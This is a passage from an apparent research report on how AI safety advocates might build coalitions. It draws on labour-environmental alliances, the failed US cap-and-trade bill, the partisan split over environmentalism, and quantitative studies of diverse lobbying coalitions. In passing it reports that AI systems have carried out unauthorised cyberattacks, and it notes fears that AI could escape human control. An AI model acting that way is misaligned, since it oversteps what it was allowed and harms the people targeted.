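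Not all of the remaining unions backed LIUNA. LAWCHA's *The AFL-CIO and Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013) credits the federation's president, Richard Trumka, with resisting pressure from LIUNA, the electricians, the Teamsters and others to endorse the pipeline outright. The federation declared support for pipelines in general without naming Keystone XL. Joe Uehlein of the Labor Network for Sustainability told Laskow that he couldn't recall the AFL-CIO staying neutral on any other jobs project in his 43 years in the movement. President Biden cancelled the permit in 2021, and the company then abandoned the pipeline.

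Uehlein thought the environmental movement needed its own jobs programme, with jobs that already existed. May Boeve, the director of the climate group 350.org, admitted to Laskow that it was hard to name joint projects because "a lot of the examples are of things that we want to stop." Groups that want to pause AI have the same difficulty because they can offer a construction union very little to build, which matters now that unions are divided over data centres.

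### People who belong to both movements

Scholars disagree about why some of these alliances hold and others break. In *Coalitions Across the Class Divide* (2000), Fred Rose emphasised class, arguing that unions tend to organise around their members' interests, while middle-class movements organise around ideals they consider good for everyone. Environmentalists can therefore wrongly see unions as selfish, while unions wrongly see them as sanctimonious.

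The sociologist Brian Obach argues in *Labor and the Environmental Movement* (2004) that legal and structural constraints explain the differences between unions and environmental groups better than class culture. American law, for example, requires a union to represent every worker in its bargaining unit, regardless of their views on climate change, while environmental groups depend largely on donors who chose to support the cause. If Obach is right, more cultural sensitivity would not have kept LIUNA in the BlueGreen Alliance.

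Bridging members, who belong to both movements or have worked in both, can still make cooperation easier. They know which words will offend and which facts matter to each side, and they can vouch for one group to the other. Senier, Mayer and colleagues, in *School custodians and green cleaners*, studied a campaign that brought safer cleaning products to Boston's public schools. They attribute its success partly to "bridge builders" who united the groups involved. Living in the same place can also help, because people meet repeatedly. Obach opens his book with a union official and the chair of an environmental group who both lived and worked in Fulton County, New York, where tanneries provided jobs and polluted the area.

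People with ties to both movements can't remove a conflict of interest between them. Dave Foster, a Steelworkers official who had helped lead the alliance against Maxxam, became the BlueGreen Alliance's executive director. O'Sullivan praised Foster's work as "historic and groundbreaking" in the same statement that announced LIUNA's departure from the organization.

Shared interests may matter more to a coalition than who introduces the partners. Mayer's *Blue-Green Coalitions* (2009) examines alliances over health, in which workers and residents face the same danger. He told the University of Florida that the poisons that harm people at work also escape into surrounding communities. One of his cases is New Jersey's Work Environment Council, whose campaign won the first statewide "right-to-know" law on toxic chemicals. The law could serve both workers who wanted to know what they were handling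 and neighbours who wanted to know what might leak. A separate paper also called *Blue-Green Coalitions*, written after the attacks of September 2001, suggests that environmental groups concerned with health and justice are better suited to long-term alliances with labour than groups that protect habitats.

AI safety groups have less of this common ground with unions, because tests for dangerous capabilities don't help a warehouse worker whose employer tracks her with software. The nearest equivalent to a right-to-know law may be a rule requiring companies to disclose what their AI systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. Unions could use this information to protect members, and safety groups could use it to detect dangerous capabilities.

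### Companies and the climate bill

EDF's partnership with business started well. In 1990 its president, Fred Krupp, and an electricity executive, Jim Rogers, backed a plan to reduce acid rain through cap and trade, in which a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Emissions fell far below projections, at less cost than expected. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that this success persuaded environmentalists that they could handle global warming the same way.

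The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which launched publicly in January 2007, brought together the leaders of more than two dozen large companies and several environmental organisations, including EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy. The environmentalists wanted a legal limit on carbon emissions, and the companies wanted any such law to suit their industries. Members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to long negotiations over issues such as emissions targets and which industries would receive permits. The environmentalists expected the companies to win over Republicans in Congress.

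USCAP published its plan in January 2009. In June the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, known as Waxman–Markey, by 219 votes to 212. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, but no Republican there would support any version of it, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort in July 2010.

Skocpol thinks the partnership was lopsided. Companies could negotiate for favourable terms inside USCAP while their trade associations lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had to defend whatever they agreed to, or the partnership would fall apart. They also needed a deal more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions, including free permits for polluters. When their business partners couldn't win enough votes in the Senate, the groups had no other strategy.

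She contrasts USCAP with Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations that campaigned for President Obama's health reforms. HCAN also had strict rules. Each organisation on its steering committee had to commit two staff members and at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash, although HCAN lowered the cash requirement for some smaller groups led by minorities. But it spent its money organising in dozens of states, beginning well before Obama took office. It campaigned for a "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. When the Senate wouldn't accept one, HCAN dropped the demand and kept pressing for the rest of the bill, which Obama signed in March 2010.

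Health Care for America Now (HCAN) had $47 million to spend over two years. One climate campaign, Clean Energy Works, reportedly spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Pooley, who had written a sympathetic book about USCAP before joining EDF, replied that the partnership was never meant to win alone. He considered it the main reason the bill passed the House. The campaigners had also sought alliances with unions, faith groups, veterans and outdoor enthusiasts, but none became as strong as the partnership, and many environmental groups with large memberships stayed out because the bill's contents didn't excite them. He concluded that the campaign had failed in execution rather than strategy. But the groups' lack of excitement lends some support to Skocpol's account, because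 every concession to the companies gave those groups less to fight for.

Joe Romm, a prominent climate blogger, argued in Grist that the decisive mistake was to accept the 60-vote threshold. Reid had told Krupp and Rogers, who by then ran Duke Energy, that he might use a budget procedure requiring only 51 votes, and they talked him out of it. In Pooley's book, from which Romm took the story, Rogers saw the higher threshold as insurance that the bill would meet his specifications. Skocpol, in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, answered that the option was never realistic, because more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule it out. Her evidence on that point is strong, but Romm's story suggests that Rogers would rather have risked having no law than accept one on worse terms, a risk too great for his environmental partners.

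Other explanations don't depend on the coalition. An economist reported in *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (Legal Planet, 2013) that online searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose, and that conservative representatives from poor districts with high emissions didn't vote for limits on carbon. A later study, summarised in *Learning from past climate policy failures*, estimates that lobbying by listed companies reduced the climate bill's chances by 13 percentage points. Health reform is also an imperfect comparison, because it offered benefits that families could easily see and Democrats used the 51-vote procedure to finish it. Organising in the states may have helped health reform pass without being enough to save the climate bill.

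Skocpol's point about unequal partners is more convincing than her explanation of the final defeat. A safety group that negotiates a testing law with an AI company could end up in EDF's position. The company could help write the law while its trade association, or a political committee its executives fund, worked to defeat it.

Some environmentalists doubted that the bill was worth winning. Bill McKibben, the founder of 350.org, argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a partial win helps with health care but does much less for a problem with a time limit. AI safety advocates who expect superintelligence soon could say the same about audits and disclosure rules, and would then have little reason to compromise as HCAN did.

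### The 1990 letter to the large green groups

USCAP's critics on the left thought a few national organisations had conceded too much to polluters. Activists in the Southwest had already accused similar organisations of making decisions at other people's expense. In March 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote to the "Group of Ten" leading environmental organisations, which included the National Wildlife Federation. According to High Country News' *Richard Moore challenges the big greens*, 100 cultural, community and religious leaders signed the letter. They wanted control over what happened to their land, health and jobs, whereas many of the organisations cared most about wildlife and wild places.

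The signatories criticised the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society for supporting a new national monument that included 13,000 acres of the Acoma people's ancestral lands. They also criticised the Nature Conservancy and the National Audubon Society for opposing sheep grazing by a successful Chicano business in one of the poorest parts of the country, although many people considered the grazing ecologically sound. Group of Ten organisations took money from companies such as Exxon and Dow Chemical, and the signatories argued that nobody who answered to those companies could represent the people living beside their plants.

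The activists asked the organisations to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, and not to resume until people from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff. They also asked for a detailed breakdown of their staff of non-European descent by job type and salary range. They said they hoped to work with the organisations once they had answers.

The Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project and other groups wrote a separate letter condemning the "whiteness" of mainstream environmentalism, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*. In April 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project brought activists of colour together for their own conference, according to the Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice. A national summit followed in October 1991. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address disproportionate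 environmental harm to minority and low-income communities, attention the activists had won largely through their own organisations.

The large groups changed more slowly. In May 1991 Domingo Gonzales, who advised campaigners against water pollution on the Rio Grande, was still urging the Group of Ten in the Texas Observer (1991) to support the concerns of communities of colour. Twenty years after the letter, High Country News' *The SWOP letter* reported that the large groups had sought more diverse partners, staff, boards and members. A response in High Country News' *Letter of intent* objected that this missed the purpose, because activists had been inviting environmentalists into a broader struggle for justice, not asking to join the environmentalists' agenda.

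An AI safety group that wants civil-rights partners could make the same mistake. Hiring a more diverse staff or asking a community leader to speak at a rally would not change the group's priorities. Letting partners help write the demands would give them real influence, but it would increase the risk of movement capture, in which a partner with a different priority takes over the agenda. The large green groups never faced that choice directly in 1990, because they and the activists had no shared demand to negotiate over.

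### What famous cases leave out

| Case | What each side wanted most | Shared demand | Who made the decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters and other conservationists, 1930s onwards | Game to hunt; survival of wildlife | Money for habitat | Congress set the terms; state agencies spend the money | Laws still in force |
| Seattle, 1999 | Labour standards; environmental protection | No new trade talks on existing terms | Each group planned its own protest | Talks failed, partly for other reasons; alliance faded |
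| BlueGreen Alliance and Keystone XL | Jobs; a stable climate | Public investment in green jobs | Alliance stayed neutral on the pipeline; members chose sides | LIUNA left; alliance continued |
| USCAP, 2007–10 | Favourable rules; a limit on carbon | Cap and trade | Chief executives negotiated the details | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| SouthWest Organizing Project and the Group of Ten, 1990 | Control over land, health and jobs; protection of nature | None agreed | Large groups decided alone | Separate movement grew; large groups diversified slowly |

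A single case can disprove a general rule. LIUNA's exit shows that staying neutral on a divisive project isn't always enough to protect an alliance, and New Jersey's right-to-know campaign shows that unions and environmentalists can pass a law together. Case histories can also reveal how an alliance broke down, as Mallino's remark about temporary work does.

Case studies are a poor guide to how often an approach works, because authors don't choose their cases at random. Mayer's book examines three successful alliances, according to its publisher. Failed alliances may have had equally dedicated bridging members, so he couldn't tell how much difference such people make without studying some failures. A Common Dreams article (2026) advising opponents of data centres has the same weakness. It draws on "past successes" such as the Fight for $15 minimum-wage campaign to recommend broad alliances,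 but it doesn't look for movements that built broad alliances and lost.

A reader who knew only the famous disputes would be too pessimistic about unions. People remember Keystone XL because O'Sullivan insulted his allies in public, while the cooperation between 1970 and 1985 got so little notice that a historian had to argue that it happened.

Participants also have reputations to protect. Skocpol noticed that people explaining the climate bill's defeat tended to blame others and recommend what they had always favoured. Pooley worked for the organisation he was defending, and Skocpol relied heavily on his book for her account of what USCAP's leaders were thinking. Neither could observe what would have happened if environmentalists had spent the money on local organising instead.

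AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* draws lessons for AI safety from the environmental movement's drift into party politics. It acknowledges that learning too much from a single case is risky. Adding four other famous cases reduces that risk only a little. To estimate how often mixed coalitions win, a researcher would have to start with a list of campaigns chosen without regard to how they ended.

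## How environmentalism became partisan and whether AI could follow

No Republican senator would support the climate plan that USCAP's companies and environmentalists took to the Senate, although most Republican senators had voted in 1990 for the acid-rain programme it copied. AI safety groups have reason to ask what changed, because a movement's choice of allies may also align it with a party.

Jeffrey Heninger wrote the 2024 report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* for AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI. He thinks the split was avoidable. In his summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, he argues that climate scientists and environmentalists courted Democrats and neglected Republicans who would still have listened, which gave fossil-fuel companies an opening.

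### Polls and votes

Heninger presents his polling evidence in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. The longest poll series comes from the General Social Survey, which asked thousands of Americans in most years between 1974 and 2012 whether the country spent too little on the environment. In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say yes. Republican support then rose faster, and in 1990 more than 70% of each party's supporters wanted more spending. Over the next 20 years Democratic support stayed roughly level while Republican support fell sharply. Gallup, which has asked similar questions since 1997, found a gap of 15 points that year and more than 50 points in 2021.

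Congress also became less active on the environment. Heninger counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found that Congress passed more of them from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or afterwards. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which President Reagan called "a monumental achievement". In 1992 it approved the United Nations' framework treaty on climate change without recording individual votes. But it never ratified four other environmental treaties that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

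That count is weak evidence that partisanship stopped new laws, because Congress had already written the basic statutes on air, water and waste by 1990. Partisanship has more clearly made policies less durable. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and George W. Bush refused to carry it out. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it and Biden rejoined. In 2022 Democrats passed large clean energy subsidies without any Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans repealed or shortened many of them.

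Heninger rejects explanations that would make the split inevitable. He argues that belief in small government can't explain it, because Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both held that belief and supported international action on the climate. General hostility between the parties can't explain all of it either. When the pollster Pew asked Americans in 2023 which of 21 goals should be a top priority, the parties differed most on the environment and climate change, by about ten points more than on the next issue.

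In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live to limit climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as wide in the United States as in any of the others, and in seven of them the two sides did not differ significantly. Heninger cites Britain as a country where both main parties support climate policy, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

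### Two alliances and two defeats

Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, published by AI Impacts, begins with congressional hearings in the 1980s. Al Gore, then a House Democrat, used them to fight the Reagan administration's cuts to climate research. After the drought and heat of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen said he was 99% certain that global warming had begun, a claim many of his colleagues thought premature.

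Environmental groups made climate change a main cause, partly because it gave separate campaigns for forests, clean air and energy conservation a common purpose. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, said he wanted to "ride the global warming issue" because saving energy would be right even if the theory was wrong. In 1992 Al Gore became Bill Clinton's running mate, and the Sierra Club endorsed them after mostly staying out of party contests.

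Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy. In 1991 the Marshall Institute became the first major conservative think tank to publish doubts about climate science. Most other conservative think tanks took no public position for several more years, and Heninger thinks environmentalists might have won some of them over.

Two defeats for the Democrats widened the division. In 1993 Clinton proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It exempted solar and wind power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon. Each exemption led other industries to ask for their own, and the tax failed. Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, helped by anger over the tax and by gun owners' opposition to a ban on assault rifles.

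In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that bound developed countries and exempted developing ones. Gore helped conclude such a treaty in Kyoto that December, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. Overall opinion barely changed between surveys taken before and after the administration's publicity campaign, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

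Heninger mainly advises other movements to make allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think-tank analysts, and to keep trying after one party has started to turn away. He suggests that Gore could have made his 2006 climate film with a Republican who supported limits on emissions, such as John McCain. He also warns against proposing flawed bills that are likely to fail. In his view, movements should stay out of controversies beyond their original purpose and work on local issues, where party loyalty matters less. They should also admit uncertainty in public and keep factual claims separate from policy demands.

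### Whether a different strategy would have worked

One reader would have rejected the study in a mock conference review, *A review of why did environmentalism become partisan*. The critic accepts that the parties split but finds little evidence that environmental groups could have won over Republicans in the early 1990s, or that the groups ignored them. The critic argues that Gore and Clinton made most of the decisions that Heninger blames. The critic also objects that Heninger never works out what the groups should have done, and seems to assume they could have produced "a Republican Al Gore".

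The critic suggests instead that the split was inevitable because fossil-fuel companies were powerful enough to win over a party. They fought hardest once policies seriously threatened their profits, which first happened in the 1990s. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported serious action. In the discussion under *Environmentalism in the United States is unusually partisan*, Heninger concedes that comparing countries or decades doesn't prove what would have happened, but he still considers such comparisons a useful guide.

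The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright put more blame on industry. They describe a "denial machine" of fossil-fuel companies, conservative foundations and think tanks, politicians and media figures. Common Dreams' *The Real Solution To Climate Polarization* (2016), an opinion piece urging readers to defeat Republicans, quotes Dunlap calling the party "a key cog" in this machine. Heninger uses Dunlap and McCright's counts of think-tank publications and congressional testimony, so they disagree with him mainly about who could have acted differently.

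The timing only partly fits the industry account. Until 1996 the think tanks published few sceptical documents a year, and by then the Republicans had already campaigned against the energy tax and taken the House. The partisan gap also kept growing after the Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2001. But companies could still spend money in other ways, and Republican politicians may not have needed much encouragement by then. Heninger isn't sure whether the think tanks led the politicians or followed them.

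Another explanation is party sorting, in which liberals gather in one party and conservatives in the other. If Republicans who cared about the environment left the party or died, and new members didn't share their concern, the gap between the parties would widen even if few people changed their minds. But sorting alone would leave the total number of concerned Americans unchanged. In the General Social Survey that total fell after 1990, though support for government spending in general also fell in the early 1990s. Gallup's results on global warming fit sorting better, since overall concern was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021 while the parties moved apart. Those results fit equally well with voters on each side following their own leaders.

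Sorting also doesn't explain the size of the gap. AI Impacts summarises work by the political scientist Deborah Guber, who compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. She found that the parties differed about as much over the environment as over illegal immigration, and more than over any other concern. The gap on global warming was twice as wide.

The evidence suggests that environmentalists could have narrowed the partisan split but probably couldn't have prevented it. Oil companies had strong reasons to fight environmental laws, and the more business-friendly party was their natural ally. Republicans in Congress had also been somewhat more likely than Democrats to oppose such laws for decades before 1990. Still, with more Republican allies, environmentalists might have kept some policies from being reversed.

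### Whether AI safety can afford a second cause

A July 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, drew a stricter rule from the same history, that AI safety "cannot afford a second cause". It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people start to wonder how real the asteroid is.

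The essay argues that the movement can't avoid politics, because it asks governments to regulate the richest companies on Earth. It describes the politics that the cause requires as "load-bearing", which includes limits on computing power, licences for developers and treaties. It calls everything else "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco. Each hobby opinion drives away some people who disagree with it and does nothing for the cause.

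One argument drawn from climate change is that a universal message isn't enough to keep an issue nonpartisan. Everyone has a stake in the planet, but carbon limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting the issue as left-wing. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left. Activists then confirmed Republican suspicions by taking up other progressive causes.

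The weak point in blaming progressive alliances for the partisan split is the order of events. Heninger acknowledges in his report, as his critic noticed, that nobody knows how closely environmental groups were tied to social justice when the split began. They may have adopted other progressive causes because they had already lost Republicans. Even so, these alliances could have made Republicans harder to win back. *Prospects for Climate Change Policy Reform*, a report on conservative opinion, found that the Green New Deal, a plan joining climate policy to wider economic and social reforms, was less effective with conservatives and might polarise measures that both parties had supported. The report also warned that narrow messages about innovation could become less acceptable to the left.

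Some readers of the essay thought the left was the natural ally because it already wants to regulate AI. One argued that safety researchers' dislike of the left had led many of them to join AI companies, where they helped speed up the race. Others answered that much of the left regards AI as a scam and would make a poor ally for people who think it could end the world. They also named Republicans who seem worried, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. When the essay appeared, the author could also point out that Republicans held power in Washington, but that argument became weaker in November.

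A deeper objection was that concentrated power is part of the same problem. On this view, AI is most likely to kill everyone after giving a few people extreme power over the rest, so the cause requires opposing would-be dictators and powerful companies. A reader who expects an AI system to escape human control without any human tyrant will see much of that work as a distraction. The essay's distinction can't settle this disagreement, because which opinions the cause requires depends on how people expect the catastrophe to happen.

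Another commenter thought the climate story was oversimplified. Almost half the potential voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action, so regulation doesn't always divide people by party. The commenter expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead.

The essay's rule allows many coalitions built on shared demands, such as defending state AI laws. Logrolling is harder to classify. If a safety group supports a layoff-notice bill in return for votes for audits, it is backing a second cause, but it is doing so to advance AI safety. Voters and legislators who see only the endorsement may not care about the reason.

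### Point by point

Harm from AI is easier to see than global warming was in 1990. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned in 2026 on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. AI systems have also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. These visible harms make AI look more like the smog and burning rivers that both parties responded to in the 1960s and 1970s, which weakens the comparison with climate change. Existential risk, however, lies in the future, as severe warming does, and a legislator can act on chatbots without accepting that this risk is real.

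Scientific agreement helped the climate movement less than expected, since Republican concern about climate change kept falling as the evidence grew stronger. AI researchers are much further from agreement about whether advanced systems will escape human control. In this respect the field resembles climate science in 1988, when some of Hansen's colleagues publicly rebuked him. Opponents of AI regulation will easily find qualified sceptics. But some of the starkest warnings come from the industry itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four.

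Climate campaigners could measure success in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Forest and wind-power campaigns could both express their results that way, which helped to join separate groups into one movement. AI has no equivalent measure, because the computing power used to train a system matters to people who fear superintelligence but does not show whether an employer's software discriminates. AI groups will find it harder to unite around one number, but they are also less likely to concentrate their efforts on one bill, as environmentalists did with cap and trade.

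AI politics has also moved much faster. The partisan gap in Gallup's polling on the environment took 24 years to grow from 15 points to more than 50, whereas politicians can now change sides on AI in months. Donald Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. By September 2026, his approach was "all gas, no brakes", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). This speed weakens both the comparison with environmentalism and Heninger's advice. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may prefer a strong law from one party now to a slow effort to win both. But a ban on superintelligence has to last, and the next government could repeal one that only one party supported.

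Leading AI companies, like oil companies, stand to lose a great deal from strict limits, but they haven't yet settled on one party. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) shows that Leading the Future, the pro-industry network, has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Public First, a safety network that received $40 million from Anthropic, is organised the same way. The comparison with oil companies is therefore weaker for now, but it could become stronger quickly, since fossil-fuel companies didn't strongly favour Republicans before the 1990s either.

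The parties' positions on AI are the closest match to what happened with environmentalism. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a day at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, called for regulation in response, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence on the first day of the new Congress, and the chair of the Progressive Caucus agreed. Trump declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports Ansari's and Trump's statements, along with an NBC exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial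 or major factor in their vote. That gap can't be compared directly with Gallup's, because NBC asked how important the issue was, not which policies voters wanted.

Neither party is united on AI. Hawley has proposed new liability for AI developers, and AP reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development. Gage divides AI politics into six factions, and populists on the left and right both oppose data centres. But the election may have pushed safety advocates towards the Democrats. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. The Democratic wave probably explains much of that, but the network's allies are still more concentrated in one party than it planned.

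The movement will also need Republican votes. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won 55 Senate seats, five short of the 60 that most bills need. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, including about a dozen Republican senators and some 30 House Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives the best odds to measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports.

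## What statistical studies say about diverse coalitions

AI safety groups will need votes from both parties, so they have reason to look for partners outside their usual circle. Famous alliances can't show how often such partners help, so political scientists have compared hundreds or thousands of bills, rules and campaigns, including many obscure ones. In most of their data, coalitions that united different kinds of groups did better. But the advantage in Congress was modest, and in Europe it reversed on issues that few lobbyists cared about.

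### Why legislators might notice an unlike partner

Legislators can predict most groups' positions on a bill, so they learn little when a civil-rights group supports a law against discrimination. But if an employers' association supports the same law, legislators learn that the opposition may be weaker than they had assumed. Political scientists call this a signal, an act that legislators can see and use to infer something they can't see, such as how many voters and colleagues would accept the law.

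Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) studies groups that lobby for poor Americans and have little money of their own, focusing on the Congress of 1995–96, which passed a major welfare reform. She argues that dissimilar partners bring different skills and contacts, and that their agreement suggests a proposal has wide appeal. Because such alliances are hard to hold together, legislators can also infer that the members care enough to make the effort.

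The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz applies the idea to the chairs of congressional committees, who decide which few bills their committees will consider. A chair weighs how much she wants a bill against its chance of passing. Suppose she values one bill at 10 but gives it a 10% chance, and values another at 4 but gives it a 40% chance. The expected values are 1 and 1.6, so she should choose the second. She doesn't know how other legislators will vote, but she can see which groups have taken sides. Farmers, hospitals and churches matter to different legislators, so a bill that all three support will probably get more votes.

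### Bills, agency rules and European lobbying

Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, tested whether bills with more diverse support are more likely to advance, using 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. He took organisations' public positions on the bills from MapLight, a non-profit that collects them, and sorted the organisations into 430 interests, each an industry or cause. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group count as three. For each bill he subtracted the number of interests opposed from the number in support. He counted a bill as successful if a committee held a markup (a session in which members amend a bill) or sent it to the full chamber.

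Lorenz compared bills one standard deviation above the average on this measure with bills one standard deviation below it. The more diversely supported bills were 9.3% more likely to succeed, which must mean percentage points, given his other figures. In the same comparison for the number of organisations, bills supported by more organisations were 10.8% less likely to succeed. Campaign contributions made no clear difference. *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz's LegBranch summary of the later journal article, reports the same pattern.

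The bills in that comparison differ by about 18 interests, which is far more than most alliances could add. The average bill in the sample had fewer than 13 organisations lobbying on it in total. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (Newmark and Nownes, 2025) surveyed more than 2,000 state lobbyists and found that coalitions tend to have ten groups or fewer.

Lorenz's coefficients allow a rough estimate of the effect of a smaller change. If a bill has a 30% chance of committee attention and its supporters already outnumber its opponents, ten more supporters, each from a new industry or cause, would raise that chance to about 34%, while ten more from interests already on its side would lower it to about 27%. A single supporter from a new industry or cause would add less than half a percentage point.

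Additional supporters seem unlikely to harm a bill. Lorenz suggests that coalition work burdens its members, but many groups may also rally behind bills that are already at risk of failing.

Lorenz also grouped together everyone on the same side of a bill, whether or not they had spoken to each other, so his evidence is more about diverse support than coalitions as this report defines them. A safety group and a union that wrote separate letters would score the same as a pair that spent months negotiating a joint campaign.

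Studies of federal agencies come closer to measuring actual cooperation. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed rules from 2005 to 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that mixed different types of organisation, but did not favour bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* uses similar data on groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Joining a coalition did not predict influence for these groups, but a coalition's mix of organisations and its financial capacity did. The finding on financial capacity is compatible with Lorenz's, since paying for lawyers and research is different from giving to campaigns.

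Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) examined 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She measured the variety of economic and social interests in each coalition and whether the coalition got the policy it wanted. More diverse coalitions did significantly better on issues that drew a lot of lobbying and worse on issues that drew little.

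| Study | Sample | Measure of diversity | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 4,757 bills in Congress, 2005–14 | Supporters' interests minus opponents' interests | Committee markup or report | 9.3 points higher for a rise of two standard deviations |
| Dwidar | Nearly 350 federal rules, 2005–15 | Types of organisation signing together | Agency favours the coalition's recommendations | Positive for mixed organisations; no advantage for bipartisan coalitions |
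| Junk | 122 coalitions on 50 issues in five countries | Economic and social interests represented | Coalition gets its preferred policy | Positive on salient issues; negative on others |

### Coalitions that march and strike

These studies leave out protests, strikes and boycotts. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews the sociological research on alliances between movements, much of it case studies. Groups are more likely to ally if their members already know each other, their beliefs are compatible, they have staff and money to spare, and they have professional leaders or broad goals. A common threat can bring together groups that would otherwise stay apart.

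Partners that plan events together over a long period need to agree on more than casual allies do. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance campaigners and consumers all wanted pure food. The farmers blamed eastern big business for adulteration, the temperance campaigners thought impure food encouraged drinking, and the consumers' league appealed to women's responsibility for the household. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu found that these different reasons helped broaden the alliance.

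Alliances last longer when partners come to trust each other, but trust may not be enough once the threat has gone. Many Democrats left the movement against the Iraq war when their party won the White House, and the antiwar coalition broke up. Unions provided staff and communications for a labour and environmental network in Wisconsin that lasted ten years. The loss of that support contributed to its collapse.

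Van Dyke and Amos found much less research on whether coalitions win. Their best evidence includes Almeida's comparison of campaigns against free-market reforms in five Latin American countries, in which movements with broad coalitions were more successful. Jones and colleagues compared 14 protest events and found that turnout was higher when one organisation led the planning and others concentrated on recruiting. Comparisons this small can't separate a coalition's effect from other differences between the cases. For example, a reform that angered more people could have both brought in more partners and frightened the government into retreating.

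### Whether winning causes diversity

The larger studies have a similar problem. Groups prefer to work on causes that can win, so diverse support may be a result of a bill's good prospects rather than a cause of them.

Suppose 50 bills each have a 40% chance of passing and another 50 each have a 10% chance. Diverse coalitions support 40 of the strong bills and 10 of the weak ones, but their support has no effect. On average, 17 of the 50 bills with diverse support would pass (34%), compared with 8 of the other 50 (16%). A researcher who couldn't tell the strong bills from the weak ones would conclude that diversity had roughly doubled a bill's chances.

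Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a coalition if they see its bipartisan membership as a sign that it will succeed. This fits the theory that diversity works as a signal, but it also means that some of the effort researchers credit to the coalition can come from groups' expectation of success.

Phinney found that diverse coalitions are more likely to form when a contest is close and the issue is prominent. If groups recruit partners unlike themselves mainly for difficult fights, a simple comparison will instead underestimate how much those partners help.

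A bill's content could explain both who supports it and whether it succeeds. In a 2023 working paper, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated how moderate or partisan 1,007 bills in Congress were, and found that moderate bills advanced further. Moderate bills may also appeal to a wider range of groups. If so, an advocate would gain little by recruiting new partners for a partisan bill without changing its content.

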